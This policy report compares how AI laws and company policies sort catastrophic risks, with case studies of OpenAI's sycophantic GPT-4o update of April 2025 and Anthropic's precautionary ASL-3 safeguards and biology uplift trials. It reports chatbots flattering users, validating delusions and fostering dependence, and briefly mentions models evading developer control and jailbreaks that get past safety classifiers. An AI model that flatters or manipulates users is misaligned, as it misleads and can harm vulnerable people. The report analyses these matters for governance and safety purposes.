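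California also uses a short list. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if it arises from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The number determines which developers must consider these harms, but neither the number nor the list depends on how well anyone understands the harms.

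Such lists are already growing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported in November that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains its own more powerful successor. In the same week, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state authority to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns when a catastrophe is imminent. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. A power to order a shutdown suits an emergent problem much better than a longer list does, if officials learn of the danger in time.

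### How the European Code looks for risks

The Act leaves open how a developer should look for systemic risks. Independent experts therefore wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's steps differ in how much they assume people can know beforehand.

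| Step | What the developer does | Regime the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Specified risks | Assesses four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Well-understood, at least as to which hazards matter |
| Search for other risks | Compiles and examines further risks to health, safety, security, rights and society | Expert-analysable |
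| Scenarios and analysis | Describes how each harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates probability and severity | Expert-analysable |
| Acceptance | Compares the results with criteria set in advance, allows a safety margin, and decides whether to proceed | Expert-analysable |
| Monitoring after release | Gathers evidence from use and reports serious incidents | Emergent |
| Similarly safe models | Omits independent outside testing if the model closely resembles an acceptable earlier one | Well-understood |

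Developers search for risks beyond the four specified ones mainly by using what they already know about the model and others like it, so they find risks that specialists can imagine. The monitoring is more likely to reveal emergent problems that arise only when millions of people use a product.

The four specified risks also differ in how well they suit the later steps. Under the Code, developers should define measurable tiers of model capability for these risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is feasible for cyber offence, because a tester can have a model try to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. Defining tiers is harder for harmful manipulation, because the effect depends on who is using the model, for how long, and what they already believe. A test of persuasion in a single conversation may reveal little about the effect of a product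 that somebody uses every day for a year.

The lighter treatment of similar models saves a developer from commissioning a full set of outside tests for every minor update. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmark tests. The two models must also have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk.

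For weapons, this exemption is a reasonable way to save work, because a model with no more knowledge of chemistry than its predecessor probably gives no more help with chemical weapons. It is less reasonable for hazards that come from a model's behaviour. A small change in training can alter behaviour in unrelated areas, as with the models trained to write insecure code, and quick benchmark tests may not reveal it. A rule based on known differences therefore gives little protection against unexpected ones. The exemption would be safer if it covered only hazards for which tests have a good record of predicting what happens in use.

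### Whether fixed tiers move harm instead of removing it

Even a complete and accurate list might fail because of how companies respond to it. Paz argues that firms reorganize around the boundaries of any fixed tier. A company can split a high-risk system into modules that each escape the definition, rename it, move the work to another country, or leave the risky step to its customers. Regulators then see less harm where they are looking, while it grows elsewhere. A system can also become dangerous without any technical change when somebody makes it part of a larger chain of decisions. Paz doubts that finer categories or more data would help. He sees risk as a property of the interactions among companies, users and rules rather than of a product.

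A compute threshold can miss models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far less computation. New York's legislators addressed this loophole in the bill they passed in June 2025, which covered some models made by distilling a frontier model.

Paz, however, offers no data on how much harm moves in this way. The mechanism is believable, but a rule is still good if it shifts a tenth of the harm elsewhere and probably not if it shifts nine tenths. He also makes European law sound more static than it is. Under the AI Act, risk management continues for as long as a high-risk system is in use, and a substantial change to the system requires a new conformity assessment.

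Paz proposes instead to map the people and incentives involved, simulate a policy before adopting it, and revise it as its effects appear. This could expose an easy loophole before a law passes, but he accepts that the simulations would not be predictions. A company also couldn't learn from a simulation what the law requires of it. Paz concedes that sorting by risk works reasonably well where cause and effect are stable, so his objection is strong only for emergent problems.

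The best defence of lists and numbers is that they help regulators decide where to look with little effort. The *Overview* traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when officials wanted to concentrate limited resources on the most serious problems and leave other firms alone. Training compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can roughly check it from the hardware involved, and it loosely tracks a model's ability. A developer that knows early whether its model will cross the threshold can also plan and budget for the legal duties.

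An invented example shows how good the filter has to be. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full assessment of one model costs one unit. Assessing them all costs 200 units. A compute threshold that picks out 30 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, saves 170 units and misses one dangerous model, so it is worth having unless missing that model does more than 170 units of harm. Now suppose that distillation brings three more of the dangerous models below the threshold. It then picks out 27 models, saves 173 units and misses four dangerous models, so it is worth having only if the average harm from a missed model is below about 43 units.

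If a missed model could cause a catastrophe, neither version of the filter is enough by itself. Regulators also need a way to catch dangerous models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them, which California's law lacks. Crossing the threshold should only start the assessment, because regulators can't tell from a count of operations which regime a model's hazards belong to.

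### A hazard scale borrowed from reactors and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal of November 2026, would replace such rough filters with official levels of danger. It criticises the current arrangement, in which AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and follow the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

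The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories by how far the serious consequences of an accident could reach if nothing held the material back. They could extend beyond the site in category 1, across the site in category 2, and only to the immediate area in category 3. Large reactors belong in category 1. For most other buildings, staff list the radioactive materials inside and compare each amount with a published threshold. The category 3 thresholds are calculated as roughly the amount of material that, if released, would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem within a day.

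Where a building holds several materials, staff work out each one's fraction of its threshold and add the fractions up. For example, the category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 is 38.6 grams. A building with 20 grams of plutonium-239 and half the threshold amount of another material scores 0.52 + 0.5 = 1.02, so it reaches category 3. The operator must then produce a detailed safety analysis for the department to approve. The plutonium threshold used to be 8.4 grams, and the department raised it after adopting newer estimates of how the material harms the body. The department could correct the number without redesigning the scale because everyone knew what the number stood for. Nobody can correct 10^25 in the same way, since it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

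Biosafety levels leave more to judgement. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health describe four:

- Level 1 is for well-known microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and ordinary good practice is enough.
- Level 2 is for agents of moderate hazard, and adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray.
- Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and adds controlled airflow.
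- Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which are often fatal and may have no vaccine or treatment, and requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

To choose a level, staff consider how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, how ill people become and what the planned experiment involves. They can draw on a long record of accidents and illness. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of laboratory-acquired infection. The system also sensibly keeps an agent closely related to a level 4 agent at level 4 until there is enough data to move it. The European list, by contrast, leaves an unlisted use in the lowest tier.

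Both scales began with problems that experts could analyse. Specialists studied a stable cause of harm for decades, then turned their findings into tables and procedures that others could follow. An AI hazard scale would need similar knowledge, which experts don't have for all three hazards in the proposal.

Weapons come closest to being a risk that can be divided into meaningful levels. Specialists know the main steps in making a known chemical or biological agent and where most people who try fail, so they can test whether a model helps with those steps. The answer depends on who is asking, because advice that is useless to an expert may be decisive for a student. Nor can anyone ethically test the whole process. Despite these limits, a panel of specialists could define such levels.

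Cyberattacks are a mixed case. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill directly on real software, probably more easily than they can measure its help with weapons. But the damage that skill could do is much less stable. Forty grams of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is now, whereas a given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous as defenders repair their software, perhaps with the same model, and more dangerous when attackers find a new way to use it. Officials could set levels for cyberattacks, but they would have to keep revising them.

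Very little of the kind of knowledge that supports either scale exists for loss of control. Specialists disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen. There is no inventory to weigh, and a model's behaviour depends on its tools, its permissions and the other systems around it. Levels for this hazard would look as exact as the nuclear categories but would be based mostly on opinion.

The proposal would have agencies test the levels against real incidents, which should help most with hazards that have already caused some. This probably means cyberattacks and models escaping restrictions, but not weapons of mass destruction, where any incident would come too late to be useful. A single scale also doesn't show which safeguard a model needs. Protecting a model from theft is important if outsiders might use it to make a weapon, but it does little if the danger is how the model behaves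 inside the company that built it. Three scales with different review dates would represent the risks more accurately, and the one for loss of control could adopt the biosafety rule that an unfamiliar case stays at a high level until the evidence justifies a lower one.

The proposal's second element may address emergent problems better than the scale would. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. The precedents are bank supervision and the oversight of nuclear power plants. The examiners could notice a hazard that no scale includes. But the proposal doesn't specify whether they could stop a training run or a release. And if their main task is to check that safeguards match a model's official level, they will have little time to look for anything else.

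## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, then withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy: a model tells users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

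### Several good changes that combined badly

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals rate qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate that model before release.

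For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 6 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 2.5 points. Any one change leaves the frank answer 3.5 points ahead, so an engineer testing it alone sees nothing wrong. All three together put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

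User ratings are a risky training signal. *CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 paper from a team that runs chatbots for the public, reports that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained on those ratings learns to be ingratiating. The paper still uses the ratings to help rank candidate responses, but warns against training on them directly.

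Heavier optimisation makes a small bias worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses a method in which a developer has the model write N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more extreme responses. If one response in ten is flattering and flattery always gets the top rating, a developer who generates ten responses will keep a flattering one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

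### What the checks found, and how OpenAI withdrew the update

The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, and OpenAI's separate framework for severe risks covered dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day.

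OpenAI says some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought this one "felt" slightly off, but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about sycophancy, rather than only a vague unease.

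Managers had to choose between good numbers and subjective doubts, and they chose the numbers, which OpenAI now calls "the wrong call". The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **April 27 (Sunday):** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.
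- **April 28 (Monday):** OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The withdrawal removed the worst of the flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form.

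### Why the tests could not reveal the problem

None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, so good scores were not evidence that the model avoided it. The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and flattering answers may do as well on all of these as helpful ones. The test relied on users' approval, which engineers had also used as part of the model's training.

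A small trial also contains very few of the people at greatest risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 people, that would be about seven. If a new model raised the figure by half, staff would see ten or eleven, which they could easily put down to chance. The same rise among 500 million users would affect another 175,000 people. Staff would also have had to look for such cases, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

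Changes over time also matter. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' responses to delusional users, found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a bad behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. The auditors also got quite different results from the public chat interface and from the API, which programmers use for automated tests, so a developer could run thousands of these tests and still misjudge how the product behaves for the public.

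### Was the hazard emergent, or did OpenAI just lack a test?

OpenAI treated a change in the model's manner as routine product work. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its process for reviewing general behaviour was less formal than the one for the safety risks it tracked. Running the usual checks and releasing if the results are good suits a well-understood problem. But the harm depended on how the model and a very large number of people, some of them lonely or ill, responded to each other over days and weeks, which is typical of an emergent problem. Such a problem needs small, reversible steps. The A/B test resembled one, but staff used it to measure popularity, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts.

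There is a good case that experts could have analysed the hazard and that OpenAI hadn't built a test for it. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's own published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though people who were already struggling may simply have used ChatGPT more. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

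In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages, so specialists already had some means of detecting the problem. This is a single case, and it dates from May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

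The evidence on the other side is about people more than models. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It has since grown considerably. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that nearly half of those chats concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. People also reacted to the remedy. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and by October Altman was promising friendlier personalities again. A test written in 2024 would have missed much of this change in how people used and responded to the models.

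The two readings fit different parts of the hazard. Specialists can test whether a model praises bad ideas, and a decent test would probably have caught the April update. The effect of months of agreement on a particular person is emergent. OpenAI made an avoidable mistake about flattery, but fixing it would not have protected Brooks, who was using the version OpenAI had judged good enough to restore.

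### What OpenAI changed, and what it then measured

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. The first promise matters most, because it gives weight to the kind of warning that managers had overridden, but it is also the hardest to keep under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

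That same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users were in distress or emotionally dependent. The table converts the percentages to numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and adds the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's tests.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
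|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and the groups overlap. Because the signs are so rare, a detector that is only occasionally wrong can still flag more healthy people than ill ones. The test scores also need care, because OpenAI chose cases likely to make its models fail, and clinicians judging the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Even so, OpenAI learned from writing these tests how poorly GPT-5 handled delusion and dependence, which it had not known in August when it released the model and listed "minimizing sycophancy" among its advances. It then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal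 mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

### The lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say it is a product with a defective design.

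Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to build dependency. These are allegations, and they cover much more than the April 2025 update, which was fully live for only a few days. The classification of the hazard may still matter in court, because a company is easier to excuse if nobody could have analysed the hazard beforehand, so evidence that OpenAI could have tested for it helps the plaintiffs.

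### Whether a reliable test exists now

Tests for flattery have improved, but a simple one can mislead. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two reasons for a model to change its answer. In "unsupported yielding", the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without new information, while in "rational updating" it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of unsupported yielding but fail every case of rational updating, so a developer has to measure both.

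Reducing one kind of sycophancy also doesn't reduce others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared several ways of reducing it. Depending on the method, about 25% to 55% of the model's feedback on users' work was positive. But when users asked for personal advice, the model accepted their framing in 93–100% of cases, whatever the method. Sycophancy may also be growing across the industry. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026), Губайловский reported a Stanford study of the known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but agreeing with the user had become more common.

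OpenAI's newer safeguards deal with risk that builds up gradually. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to use "safety summaries", short notes on worrying signs in a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as temporary and limited to serious concerns. In internal tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses dependence with a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

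OpenAI now also tests models in long conversations with simulated users, who react to the model's responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published that August, reports that the new default model for paying users gave acceptable responses on emotional reliance 96.1% of the time. That means about two bad responses in a conversation with fifty responses, though the test cases are deliberately hard. The model's score on self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. The trial measured harmful responses as well as popularity, but it may have included too few people in crisis to reveal an increase. Alternatively, the simulated users may behave unlike real ones. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, neither result is a safe basis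 for a release.

Common Sense Media, a child safety group that tested ChatGPT for Teens, is less reassured than OpenAI. In October 2026 it rated the product an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Developers have usable tests for flattery in a single response and rougher ones for a long conversation, but no reliable test for the effect on a person over months, because simulated users can't become dependent on a chatbot. Measuring that effect would take longer studies like the one with 981 volunteers, repeated as models change, along with gradual releases that staff can halt when signs of distress rise. Those releases need enough people to watch for the signs, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers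 who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they are supposed to find.

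## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold and the evidence that would not settle it

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released its April 2025 update. A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had many tests of whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the results didn't settle the question. Anthropic had a policy for deciding such questions, and it has since rewritten much of that policy, partly because it had trouble applying it.

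### From fixed tests to a reasoned case

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from an AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website. Like most of the policies that followed, it tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic had to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It named each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely after the biosafety levels that laboratories use. ASL-2 was the baseline for models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards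 models several generations away would need.

This design treats biological risk as expert-analysable, and it also assumes that specialists know in advance which safeguards will be enough.

The 2023 version was closer to a checklist because it required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also gave up a promised sixfold safety buffer because nobody could measure abilities well enough to say how large the buffer needed to be. It moved full assessments from every three months to every six because running the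 tests had left testers little time to improve them.

By May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force. To show that a model was far enough from a threshold, Anthropic had to do four things:

- Identify the likeliest and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
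- Try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful answers, using a version of the model without its safety training.
- Forecast whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next assessment.

Removing the safety training matters because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Doubts about the tests were therefore a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas under a fixed list of tests, a model that stayed below the pass mark needed no stronger safeguards, however poor the tests were.

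Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3, and needed ASL-3 safeguards, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined.

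### The precautionary activation for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before, though it hadn't concluded that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but Anthropic wrote in its report on the activation that Opus 4 did clearly better on the key evaluations, so it could no longer rule out the need. One evaluation was a controlled study in which novices worked on the acquisition stage of a biological weapon with or without the model. *Dual-Use Risk*, a lesson from an online course, puts the gain from using the model at 2.53 times. That gain was too large to dismiss, but it didn't show that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory.

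In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the danger as "uplifting a novice terrorist" and said that if the company couldn't rule this out, "we want to bias towards caution". This is precautionary activation, in which a company applies a threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

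Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the classifiers the company switched on, which are separate AI programs that check each request and answer and block a narrow range of content about weapons. They are trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and are meant to stop someone from getting extended help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also monitored for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and paid outsiders to find them. Once a jailbreak was found, Anthropic could generate many similar examples and train a new classifier on them.

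Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to guard against theft. Two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that store the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice and stop the transfer.

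The tests and the safeguards address different kinds of problem. A particular model's knowledge of biology is fairly stable, but attackers respond to each new classifier by looking for another way past it. Anthropic expected users to find new jailbreaks and planned to keep repairing the system, so it governed this part of the hazard as emergent.

Earlier in May, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this threshold was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is plausible, but outsiders will find it harder to trust the result when a company changes a standard just before having to meet it.

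Anthropic chose its safeguards as a precaution, but it still had to check that they were running. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers had not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The company found no evidence of misuse but accepted that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a summary on the investment site Webull.

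### Tests that every capable model passes

By February 2026 the doubt about Opus 4 had become a general problem, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models could pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Other companies' models had similar knowledge of biology. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025.

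An invented example shows why such a test stops being useful. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is truly dangerous, meaning that it would enable a novice to make a weapon, and a 70% chance that it is merely knowledgeable. Truly dangerous models always pass the test, and merely knowledgeable ones pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

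(0.30 × 1) ÷ (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 0.965 ≈ 0.31

A pass raises the specialist's estimate that the model is dangerous from 30% to only 31%. The same test would have been much more informative when models knew less. If merely knowledgeable models passed only 10% of the time, a pass would have raised the estimate to 81%. With current models, a failure would prove that the model was safe, since dangerous models never fail in this example, but the specialist should expect a failure only 3.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.05).

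More tests of the same kind add little evidence. Ten passes in a row would raise the figure to 42% if the tests were independent, but they wouldn't be, because a model that knows enough to pass one will usually pass the rest. The specialist needs a test that a model can't pass on knowledge alone.

### Novices in a laboratory

The obvious candidate is a wet-lab trial, in which people work with real cells and chemicals. Anthropic mentions supporting an extensive one but doesn't name it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial, with 153 participants. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. Most of the 153 were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in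 biology, organised the trial.

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all with their safety classifiers off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

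Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it. A computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had a very different result. The table shows the share of correct answers for the computer-based trial and the share of successful participants for the laboratory trial.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Computer: all biology questions | over 17% | about 5% |
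| Computer: virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Laboratory: growing and maintaining cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI may still have helped people in the laboratory trial. Those who had it grew their cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The 2.53-fold gain in Anthropic's acquisition study falls just inside that range. The two studies measured different things, but the trial hardly contradicts the result that had worried Anthropic.

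The trial was inconclusive largely because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a companion survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups, which was also far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

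Those figures show how much the specialist in the invented example should learn from the trial. Suppose a harmless model would produce no significant difference 95% of the time. If "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds, a dangerous model would also produce no significant difference 64% of the time, and the specialist's estimate falls from 31% to 23%. If it means trebling them, the estimate falls to 11%. How much the trial should reassure the specialist therefore depends on how much help counts as dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on this. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help", with no number given.

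The trial was also out of date by the time the results appeared. Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 while the participants were still at work. Anthropic says a main reason such studies leave the question open is that stronger models are available before the studies are finished.

How much the newer models would change the result depends on why the older ones helped so little. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill picked up by watching and doing. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and reported in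 November in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice. They recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, whereas models from 2026 recommend the right ones.

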